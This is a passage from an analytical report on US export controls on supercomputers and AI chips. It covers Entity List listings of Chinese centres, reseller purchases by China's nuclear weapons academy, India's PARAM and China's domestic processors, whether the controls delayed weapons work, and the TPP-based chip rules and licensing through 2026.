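By April 2021, nuclear weapons were one of several reasons given for the listings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) said that seven organisations supported China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction. It did not specify which organisation did what, so it does not establish that any particular one was suspected of nuclear work. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted by Verdict, called supercomputing vital for "perhaps almost all" modern weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. By that reasoning, almost any large computing centre with military customers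 could be listed.

Much of the public discussion was about hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. One of the seven was Phytium, a processor designer in Tianjin. According to an article republished by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), this trade had been legal until then and was hard to regulate because the same chips could go into a commercial data centre or a military supercomputer.

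The 2021 round added the last four of China's seven national supercomputing centres to the list. The centres had many civilian customers. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's blacklisted supercomputer organisations*, the Shenzhen centre had served more than 30,000 clients in China and Southeast Asia, while the Wuxi centre's work included biomedicine, marine science and oil exploration. The ban applied to each centre as a whole, so these customers also lost access to new American equipment there. A performance threshold with separate civilian and military limits would at least have been intended to spare them.

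### Subsidiaries and intermediaries in 2025 and 2026

In 2015 the bureau did not list Inspur, the company through which Intel had supplied Tianhe-2. It added the parent company, Inspur Group, only in March 2023. Suppliers were then unsure whether they could keep selling to its subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

In March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added six subsidiaries to the Entity List, accusing them of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for government or military supercomputers (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). It added four other companies for helping to develop exascale machines, and said they had done significant manufacturing for Sugon. The restrictions on all ten also covered certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The bureau did not mention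 nuclear weapons in its stated reasons.

Naming subsidiaries one at a time is slow, so in September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports an estimate that this covered 20,000 more companies in China alone. China retaliated, and the United States suspended the rule for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met that autumn. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

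The bureau also stopped adding new listings. It had made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but Koren and Spicher counted none from October 2025 to late June 2026. They argue that a list that stops growing becomes less useful because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. For example, one company listed in 2019 over electronics for Iranian weapons changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and the bureau had to update the entry each time.

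In November 2026 the bureau listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the bureau did not say any diversion had taken place. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed was passing restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, more than a year before the listing.

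### The weapons institute that kept buying

The China Academy of Engineering Physics develops and maintains China's nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department listed it on 30 June 1997, so it has been under this kind of ban much longer than the supercomputing centres. If a listing could keep American computing hardware from any organisation, it should have kept it from the academy.

Lin and Strumpf examined the academy's procurement documents for the Wall Street Journal and found that it had bought American-designed chips at least a dozen times in the two and a half years before January 2023. Many of the chips went to its laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions. In November 2020 the academy sought computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, including four V100s, a powerful data-centre model.

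The academy could get chips without smuggling them into China, because small Chinese companies that could buy them on the open market filled most of its orders. Some versions were sold on Taobao, a Chinese shopping website. Nvidia said that the chips in the academy's research were ordinary graphics chips, and that no company could track where millions of personal computers ended up. In June 2020 the bureau had added ten organisations that the academy owned or operated to its list, along with 17 aliases, but resellers could still buy chips under their own names.

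Better enforcement could have raised the academy's costs. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told the Journal that distributors should not be allowed to sell this technology to unknown users. Such a rule would be practical for expensive data-centre chips, but much less so for gaming cards. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) notes that Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card the academy's researchers used, has the same silicon as one of the company's data-centre products.

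Listed institutions have also obtained chips that the United States has restricted for all Chinese buyers since October 2022. C4ADS, a research group that worked with the New York Times, found some listed institutions in Chinese procurement documents for these chips. In March 2026 the German broadcaster DW (2026) reported that Beihang University, listed since 2001, and the Harbin Institute of Technology, listed since 2020, had recently acquired servers with Nvidia's A100 chips.

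The Journal's evidence about how the weapons academy used its chips is weaker than its evidence about the purchases. The reporters found at least 34 papers from the previous decade in which the academy's scientists mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts thought at least seven could be relevant to maintaining nuclear weapons. Six of the seven were about inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers make a small amount of fuel undergo reactions like those in a thermonuclear weapon. The seventh had applications in fluid dynamics and explosion mechanics.

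Fusion experiments matter to weapons designers because they produce data without a nuclear test. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University who reviewed the papers, said that the United States and other countries use such experiments to refine the programs that help them maintain their weapons. But the academy's scientists described using the chips to improve the fusion devices. None of the seven papers, as the Journal described them, reported simulating a warhead. Scientists would be unlikely to publish such a simulation, so the papers cannot rule out that the academy also used American chips in its secret work.

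The papers also do not show how much the academy depended on American chips. A research group that used a gaming card might have managed with a Chinese processor or a slower program. To find out whether the ban delayed the work, the reporters would have needed to know what the academy failed to buy, how much extra it paid its resellers, and how long it waited.

The size of the orders suggests a limit to what resellers could supply. Tianhe-2 contained about 80,000 Intel chips, according to MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban*, and its upgrade needed tens of thousands more. An order that large is hard to hide from the manufacturer, and the Commerce Department stopped it. The academy's 2020 tender was for only 109 chips. However, Nvidia rates a V100 at about seven teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so even the four V100s in that tender had a combined peak speed about 28 times what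 the Cox Committee had associated with three-dimensional weapons modelling.

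## What denied countries built instead, and whether their weapons work slowed

A buyer that cannot get an American computer can go to a reseller, as China's weapons academy did, or build its own. India and China both built their own and publicised many of the machines, so outsiders can date them and compare their speeds. Far less is public about weapons work, and a two-year wait for a computer might delay a warhead by two years, a few days or not at all.

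### India's two Crays

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer, to forecast the monsoon. Washington considered it too sophisticated for India to have. In October 1987 India settled for the single-processor X-MP/14 in a $20 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The computer went to a weather centre in New Delhi and stayed under direct American security until 1994, Martin and Raghuram (1996) report in *Fray over Cray*.

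These safeguards seem to have had some effect. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites Indian press reports that scientists tried to use the weather computer for urgent work on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles but were not allowed to.

Cray applied in 1990 for a licence to sell another machine, this time to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built the $10 million computer while American agencies argued for two years about how to keep it away from nuclear and missile work. According to Auerbach, India gave up in December 1992, though Johnston dates the deal's collapse to 1993. By then the design was 11 years old and Cray could not find another buyer, so it used the machine to test replacement parts.

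### The PARAM computers

India had started its own programme before that second application. It set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build a parallel computer with a peak speed of one gigaflop, and C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991. In *Supercomputing in India* (2019), Kuvelkar, a C-DAC director, traces the centre's founding to an American refusal to sell India a weather computer, but leaves out the smaller Cray that India did get. According to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), the first PARAM took 300 person-years and cost 370 million rupees, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million.

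C-DAC built its computers with foreign processors. The PARAM 8000 linked many transputers, chips that the British company Inmos had designed to work in parallel. Geospatial World notes that the American embargo did not cover them because they were English. Later models used American processors, such as Sun's UltraSPARC II in a 100-gigaflop version. According to Computerworld, the machines consisted mostly of standard components. One exception was a communications chip that C-DAC designed and had made abroad.

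By 1993 the latest PARAM was, on paper, 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and it cost around $350,000. Lisa Kjaer of Cray told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. But Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project thought the American policy was vindicated because India had to develop its own supercomputer. According to Johnston, others who favoured strict controls argued that a four-year delay had postponed India's covert nuclear weapons work.

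The dates do not fit either story very well. C-DAC was already about two years old when Cray applied for the second licence, so losing that sale cannot have led to its creation. The earlier refusal and the conditions on the weather computer are more likely causes. Martin and Raghuram write that the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear research centre, and a defence research group built their own machines because the United States had barred the use of Crays for space and nuclear research. C-DAC's PARAM was also a small competitor, with 30 machines sold by late 1996, only four of them abroad.

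Cray's application was pending for at most three years, not four, if Auerbach's dates are right, and the first PARAM arrived in the middle of that period. The Bangalore institute waited closer to four years for an American supercomputer of any kind. In 1994, with a licence, IBM installed one there that could do 1.4 billion operations a second. The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998), which argues for stricter controls, reports that IBM upgraded it twice in 1997, to 5.8 billion, without a licence. IBM said it had no indication that the institute had used the machine for anything but university research.

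The best argument that the controls slowed India's weapons work is that PARAM may have been a poor substitute for a Cray. Lokesh Bhasin, a former C-DAC engineer who had helped adapt the weather centre's forecasting program for PARAM, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, replied that the program was meant for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Both men had a commercial interest, because Bhatkar's centre made PARAM and Bhasin by then worked for the company that sold Crays. But the Bhabha centre was also planning to buy a Cray in 1996, for high-speed jobs that its own parallel computers could not handle without modification. Weather models and weapons simulations both depend on fast links between processors, so a machine that performed poorly on one might well perform poorly on the other.

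Even so, the delay came when India's weapons designers had little use for a faster computer, because India had conducted only one nuclear test, in 1974. The Energy Department expected faster computers to help more after the tests of May 1998, but India already had machines in the range the department named, 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. American officials believed that PARAM ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, although GAO noted that they had not been allowed to test it. The upgraded IBM computer in Bangalore was probably faster.

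The timing of the 1998 tests had more to do with politics. The Hindu nationalist BJP had called for nuclear weapons while in opposition, and it ordered the tests about two months after taking office. If the refusal slowed any weapons work, it was more likely missile work, because missile designers do not need nuclear test data. The British government listed the Bangalore institute among the organisations that bought goods and technology for India's missile programmes.

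### Chinese processors before and after 2015

China also started with foreign chips, and its Galaxy and Dawning computers of the 1990s used American technology. But it had a supercomputer with Chinese processors four years before the United States added the builders of Tianhe-2 to its export control list.

| Computer | Year | Peak speed | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy and Dawning | 1990s | About 2,500 MTOPS | Based on American technology |
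| Sunway BlueLight | 2011 | 1 petaflop | Chinese |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | 54 petaflops | Intel |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 2016 | 125 petaflops | Chinese |
| Tianhe-2A | 2017 | 95 petaflops | Intel, with Chinese accelerators |
| Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3 | 2021 | About 1,300 petaflops each, reportedly | Chinese |
| LineShine | 2025 | 2,736 petaflops | Chinese design, maker undisclosed |

BlueLight alone ran at roughly 1,000 times the speed that the Cox Committee had associated with full three-dimensional weapons modelling, so China had passed the committee's figure well before the 2015 listings.

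BlueLight's developer later designed a processor more than 20 times as fast and put 40,960 of them into TaihuLight. In June 2016 TaihuLight ranked first in the TOP500, with 93 petaflops on the standard test. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thought the American ban had probably not affected its timing, because the designers already planned to use the Chinese chip. Government plans support this view. Scientific Computing World reports that TaihuLight's processors and the new Tianhe accelerators both came from the state's 863 programme for high technology. Qian (2016), in *China's HPC development in the next 5 years*, says China's leaders approved that programme in March 1986.

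TaihuLight was less useful for some simulations than its rank suggested. It had slightly less memory than Japan's K computer, which was about a tenth as fast. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on moving data than the one used for the ranking, it reached only 0.371 petaflops, or 0.3 percent of its peak (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). Some scientific programs, however, sustained 30 to 40 petaflops.

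The ban had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2. Its designers could no longer get Intel's accelerators (chips that take over the heaviest arithmetic), so they used a Chinese one, the Matrix-2000. HPCwire (2017) reports that the upgrade was a quarter complete in September 2017, with the rest due by November. The upgraded machine was about two years late and had a peak speed of 95 petaflops, about 14 percent below the 110 planned for 2015. It also kept 35,584 Intel processors alongside the new accelerators.

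The Chinese designers probably started work on the replacement chip, the Matrix-2000, before the embargo. Jack Dongarra, quoted by HPCwire, wrote that they took about two years after the embargo to design and introduce it. But in summer 2015, less than a year after Intel stopped deliveries, the system designer Lu Yutong presented the chip at a conference with a speed of about 2.4 teraflops, almost exactly that of the finished product. The Next Platform inferred that engineers had already developed and tested it. WikiChip also says that planning began before the embargo and that the embargo accelerated the chip's development.

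China as a whole lost even less time. Observers had expected Tianhe-2 to pass 100 petaflops with its Intel upgrade by the November 2015 ranking, and TaihuLight passed that mark seven months later. It is not publicly known whether weapons scientists who wanted the Tianhe upgrade could use TaihuLight instead.

### Exascale machines outside the rankings

The Sunway, Tianhe and Sugon teams each built a prototype for China's exascale programme. In March 2021 the full-sized Sunway and Tianhe machines reportedly sustained about 1.05 exaflops each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier*. TOP500 had reported at the prototype stage that the director of the Jinan centre expected the Sunway machine between mid-2020 and mid-2021, so it seems to have been on schedule. The United States did not list the Jinan and Wuxi centres until April 2021.

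The Sugon machine may be a better example of a ban causing delay. The Next Platform's *China Navigating The Homegrown Waters For Exascale* explains that the machine was to use processors from the Chinese company Higon, which were x86, the type Intel and AMD make. The United States listed both Sugon and Higon in June 2019. Data Center Dynamics later reported that the third exascale system, which by elimination was Sugon's, might be late. The ban is a plausible reason, but large computer projects are often late.

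The performance figures for these systems are second-hand because their operators did not submit results to the TOP500. Dongarra, who helps compile the ranking, said he had received no test results for OceanLight or Tianhe-3 and that their performance remained "a mystery", according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. Two earlier Chinese systems were reportedly entered provisionally in the 2019 ranking but withdrawn before publication. At about 260 and 315 petaflops, either would have been the fastest in the world.

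Dongarra suspected that China feared that taking first place would provoke more American restrictions, Ling reported in the South China Morning Post. James Lin, vice-director of a university computing centre in Shanghai, made a similar point at a conference in Hamburg in June 2026. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a slide on which Lin matched Chinese entries in the ranking with institutions on the Entity List. The match does not prove that American officials chose their targets from the ranking, since they would have noticed the largest centres anyway. But the fear of being listed also deprived the United States of a public source of information about Chinese computing. China had 227 systems in the ranking in November 2019 and 18 in November 2026, a drop surely due more to secrecy than to a shortage of computers.

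### LineShine and its chips

China regained first place in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, a computer at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. The United States had added the centre to its Entity List, which restricts exports, in 2021. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops on the standard test, against 1.809 for El Capitan, which the American nuclear weapons laboratories use. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it kept first place in November.

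LineShine is also better balanced than TaihuLight was. Its peak speed is about 22 times TaihuLight's, but its score on the HPCG benchmark is 59 times as high, and at 22 petaflops it exceeds El Capitan's 17.4. Its main disadvantage is that it does about 15 percent less computing per watt than El Capitan.

LineShine has 45,360 LX2 processors, each with a peak speed of about 60 teraflops, some 60 times the speed in the Cox Committee's estimate. The origin of these chips is only partly known. Dongarra's report on the system says that hardware development began in 2023 but that the processor's manufacturer and production process are undisclosed. Tom's Hardware reports that one research firm attributes the design to Huawei. The publication considers the Chinese chipmaker SMIC the obvious candidate for making the chip, but only because the alternatives seem to be closed to China.

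Lockwood tried to work out the rest from the published specifications. The memory attached to each processor looks like an older type that the Chinese company CXMT may have started shipping in 2025, and the network uses switches that Chinese factories should be able to make. But Lockwood thought a foreign plant might have done some of the processor's manufacturing or assembly. The processor uses an instruction set from Arm, a British company. Shenzhen Government Online calls the hardware and software "fully domestically developed". That may be fair for the hardware's design, but it remains unproven for its manufacture. The software includes foreign open-source programs, some of which grew out of US government-funded research.

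Lockwood argues that blacklisting Chinese centres forced China to develop its own supercomputer supply chain. This is plausible for Shenzhen, which could no longer freely buy American processors. Lu Yutong, who had presented the Matrix-2000 in 2015, led LineShine's design, so some of the experience gained from replacing Intel's chips probably carried over. But China was already making supercomputer processors, such as those in BlueLight, before any of these bans. The bans are more likely to have sped up this work and given Chinese chips guaranteed customers than to have started it.

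A single large machine also does not show how many such chips China can make. The November 2026 ranking listed no other large new system from China (TOP500, 2026), although China may again have left some undisclosed.

### From late computers to late weapons

The Tianhe-2 upgrade illustrates how a late computer could delay weapons work by a few days per simulation, by years, or not at all. A simulation that took ten days on the original machine would have taken just under six on the upgraded one at the same share of peak speed. A designer who had to wait two years for the upgrade could therefore still run the simulation, but each run would have taken about four days longer. If a missile or a factory was holding up the project, the slower computer would not have delayed it. The project would have lost the full two years only if the calculation was impossible on the old machine and the weapon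 could not go ahead without it.

The growth of China's arsenal is poor evidence of whether export controls slowed its weapons work, because the number of warheads depends mostly on plutonium and uranium, missiles and political decisions. Deployment dates are not much better, since a warhead deployed many years after China's last nuclear test in 1996 could still have relied on data from its tests. The best evidence would be a warhead that China had substantially changed since 1996 and approved by simulation alone, but China does not publish how it approves its warheads.

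The State Department has accused China of holding a secret explosive test in 2020. If the accusation is correct, China's weapons designers wanted information that their computers could not give them. The TaihuLight supercomputer had been running for four years by then, so they were more likely short of test data than of computing speed.

Russia's weapons laboratories got American computers despite the controls, so their experience can't show what denial does. It might still show how much weapons work benefits from better computers. Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, boasted that the Silicon Graphics machines were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia. Johnston cites a GAO estimate that the machines could reach 9,000 or possibly 14,000 MTOPS if linked together.

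If computer speeds double every 18 months, a tenfold improvement is worth about five years. This fits GAO's report that observers thought Russia was three to ten years behind the West in developing computers. An effective ban might therefore have kept the Russian laboratories several years behind in computing. But it might have had little effect on their weapons, because after more than 700 tests Russia could have kept rebuilding designs that it knew to work. Russian officials said they needed the computers to keep existing weapons safe and reliable, while American critics feared they would be used to design new ones. Neither claim measures how much the computers sped up or improved the work.

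To show that denial slowed weapons work, researchers would need to compare two programmes that had similar test data, materials and aims but differed in whether they could get the computers. No two countries come close to meeting these conditions. Britain has conducted about as many nuclear tests as China and could buy American supercomputers, but it has exchanged weapons information with the United States since 1958. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, but American controls covered both countries.

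The next best evidence would be a laboratory's own records from before and after a refusal, showing which calculation the designers had planned, what they did without the computer, and whether a decision about a warhead had to wait. China, Russia and India keep such records secret. GAO, the Cox Committee and the Stanford researchers discussed what weapons designers could do with faster computers, but none identified a warhead that was delayed because a computer arrived late. The public evidence is therefore enough to date several delays in getting computers, mostly of three years or less, but not to establish whether any of them delayed a nuclear weapon.

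## What controls on AI chips took from the supercomputer rules

In October 2022 the United States returned to performance limits on computing hardware exported to China, after seven years of restricting Chinese supercomputers mainly by blacklisting the institutions behind them. The new limits covered individual chips as well as whole machines, and mainly targeted artificial intelligence. The government still cited nuclear weapons as one reason, and it reused most of its old methods, including a formula for scoring hardware, a licensing threshold, different rules for different groups of countries, and screening of customers by exporters.

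### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve calculations for designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also lists military planning, electronic warfare, signals intelligence and the surveillance of Chinese citizens as uses. As evidence of nuclear work, it repeats the 2015 belief about Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 without adding details. It also quotes an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, but that forecast is weak evidence of how China uses computers.

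The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres, or a room 4 metres high and 17 metres square). Nvidia's H100 can reach 67 teraflops at 64 bits on its matrix units, twice its ordinary 64-bit speed, so about 1,500 of them would qualify. Nvidia's B300 is much slower at 64 bits, so roughly 80,000 would be needed to reach the 64-bit threshold, but about 2,700 would reach the 32-bit one. The 32-bit threshold therefore covers large AI clusters that would be poor at weapons simulation.

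The volume limit replaces an older test of how the processors were connected. Under the formulas of the 1990s and 2006, a cluster on a standard commercial network scored no higher than its fastest computer. The 2022 definition covers all the equipment within the volume limit that works as one system, however it is connected. An operator could escape the definition by spreading the racks over a larger hall, but this would require longer cables and add some delay between processors.

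The 100-petaflop threshold has no obvious connection to what weapons designers need. It is about 100,000 times the speed that the Cox Committee associated with full three-dimensional weapons modelling. Tianhe-2A, with a peak of 95 petaflops, would fall just short of it.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that certain chips or computer equipment will go into a supercomputer in China, and officials refuse by default. The requirement covers designing, building, installing, operating and repairing the supercomputer, and the usual exemption for replacement parts does not apply. The same rule applies to a weather centre's supercomputer and a weapons laboratory's, but officials decide case by case if the user's headquarters are in the United States or certain allied countries. Companies have little reason to apply when they expect a refusal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected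 only five extra licence applications a year from its controls on supercomputers and chip factories, compared with 1,600 from the new controls on chips and computers that contain them.

A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions. The first was that its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800. The second was that it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

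The bureau also claimed authority over these chips when they were made outside the United States, if their makers used certain American technology. It extended this authority to goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the four from 2015. It explained that ordinary export controls would miss many supercomputer parts because American companies design them but foreign factories make them.

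### Total processing performance and performance density

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similar version of the H100. Both kept their full computing speed for AI work and escaped the 2022 limit. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of link speed, as it explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and related documents. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it also replaced the old product of bits and operations with a more clearly defined score called total processing performance, or TPP:

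TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip can handle numbers of different bit lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest score.

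Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion separate 16-bit operations a second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

This is more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision and rated it at 148 trillion operations:

2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to get around. If a manufacturer cut an H100 into four separate chips, each would score 3,956, and a buyer could put all four on one circuit board. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the bureau added a second measure, performance density, to prevent this. It is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814:

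15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4

A quarter of an H100 would have a quarter of the score and area, so its density would still be 19.4. Export Compliance Daily lists the bands the bureau set for chips scoring below 4,800. The table combines them with the main limit.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Main control |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Main control |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lighter control |
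| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lighter control |

The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its arithmetic circuitry turned off. Its density of 2.9 put it narrowly outside the last band, and its TPP of 2,368 put it just below the band that starts at 2,400. To comply, Nvidia had to use an expensive piece of silicon to deliver about a seventh of its speed. The rules also left a small gap, because density does not matter below a TPP of 1,600. A chip equal to a tenth of an H100 would fall into that gap with a TPP of 1,582, but a buyer would need many more chips and links to do the same work.

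TPP leaves out memory, as the MTOPS rating did. To produce each word or part of a word for a single user, an AI model typically has to read all its stored numbers from memory. If those numbers take up 70 gigabytes, the H100 can read them at most 48 times a second, because its memory supplies 3,350 gigabytes per second. The H20's memory supplies 4,000, enough for 57 times a second. The H20 could therefore be faster at this task, even though its TPP is a seventh of the H100's. Training a model depends more on arithmetic, so the H100 would keep most of its advantage in training.

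TPP is also a poor measure of a chip's value for nuclear simulation. The H100 would score only 67 × 64 = 4,288 on its 64-bit speed alone, below the main limit of 4,800. A chip that did only 64-bit arithmetic, at 74 teraflops, could be faster than the H100 at weapons calculations and still fall below that limit. The density bands might cover such a chip, but the formula's designers were plainly thinking of AI.

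### Counterparts in the supercomputer rules

Nearly every part of the 2022 and 2023 rules has an equivalent in the older controls.

| Controls of 2022 and 2023 | Earlier counterpart | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| TPP limit | MTOPS limits | Scores a chip instead of a complete computer |
| Performance density | GAO's suggestion of licensing computers by their largest possible configuration | Deals with small chips that a buyer could combine |
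| Definition of a supercomputer | Limit of 195 MTOPS from 1991 | Counts all the speed within a given volume |
| Licences for parts of Chinese supercomputers | Lower limit for military buyers from 1996 | Applies whatever the machine is for |
| Groups of countries | Four computer tiers | Also depends on where the buyer's parent company is |
| Notice to the government before some sales | Ten-day notice under the 1997 law | Up to 25 days for an answer |
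| Authority over foreign-made chips | Agreements with Japan | Relies on American law instead of another government's consent |

The biggest change was in how the rules treated civilian buyers. In 1996, without a licence, a Chinese university could import a computer more than three times as fast as a military laboratory could. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military research had made it harder to tell what a product was for. The chip limit therefore applied to the whole country. Exporters no longer had to recognise a weapons laboratory behind a harmless name, as Silicon Graphics had failed to do, but the limit also stopped sales to many ordinary companies.

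In 2023 the bureau extended the chip controls to dozens of other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Its default was to approve sales there unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This works much like tier 2 of the 1996 system, except that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai counts as Chinese.

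Like the supercomputer rules, the AI chip rules required exporters to watch for warning signs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added five new ones. Some complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the chip calculation anyway. In 2006, it had replaced the MTOPS formula used for supercomputers, partly because experts could no longer agree on the results.

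### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The government came closest to reviving the computer tiers in January 2025, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Close allies would have had nearly free access to advanced chips, China and other embargoed countries almost none, and most others a limited quantity. Each country in the middle group would have had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The 1996 tiers had limited the speed of each computer but not how many a country could buy. The framework also controlled the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training.

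The framework never came into full use. Morrison Foerster writes that industry and American partners protested, and that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The bureau did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

US policy towards China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 there, although the chip was below all the published limits. It had sent Intel the same kind of direct notice in 2014. In July 2025 the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

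Later that year President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's computing speed and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials now decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory speed is one of the things TPP leaves out. AMD's MI325X, which the bureau names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Officials seem to have set the limits just above a particular product, as they had in 2002 with the 32-processor Itanium server.

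An exporter has to meet several conditions to get this review:

- The model is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of the model to China and Macau stay at or below half the number shipped to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use.
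- The sale breaks none of the rules on military users and uses.

With this change, the government went back to separating acceptable Chinese buyers from unacceptable ones, a task it had described in 2022 as increasingly difficult. The cap of one half protects American supply, but it isn't based on how much computing would be dangerous in China. The January rule took effect the day the government published it, whereas in the late 1990s the president had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days, later 60, before relaxing the main computer limit.

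The public got the details ten months later, in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of businesses it considers tied to the Chinese military.

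The approvals do not show how many chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the government's tables, dated 11 May, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". The Cox Committee had faced the same problem when it counted notices of intended exports as possible deliveries.

By then the Chinese government had become the bigger obstacle to sales. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China let in a limited number in August, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. US export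 rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the waiting chips had already reached China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Two days later the bureau's new rule on remote access came into force. Morrison Foerster puts the rule's threshold at 12 million TPP, the combined score of about 760 H200s. The rule counts the total computing power of data centres that work together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting chips between linked buildings. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain American-owned users.

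The table shows the rules as of December 2026 for a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List and is not building a supercomputer.

| Chip | TPP | Can an American company sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | With a licence, case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | With a licence, case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | With a licence, case by case |
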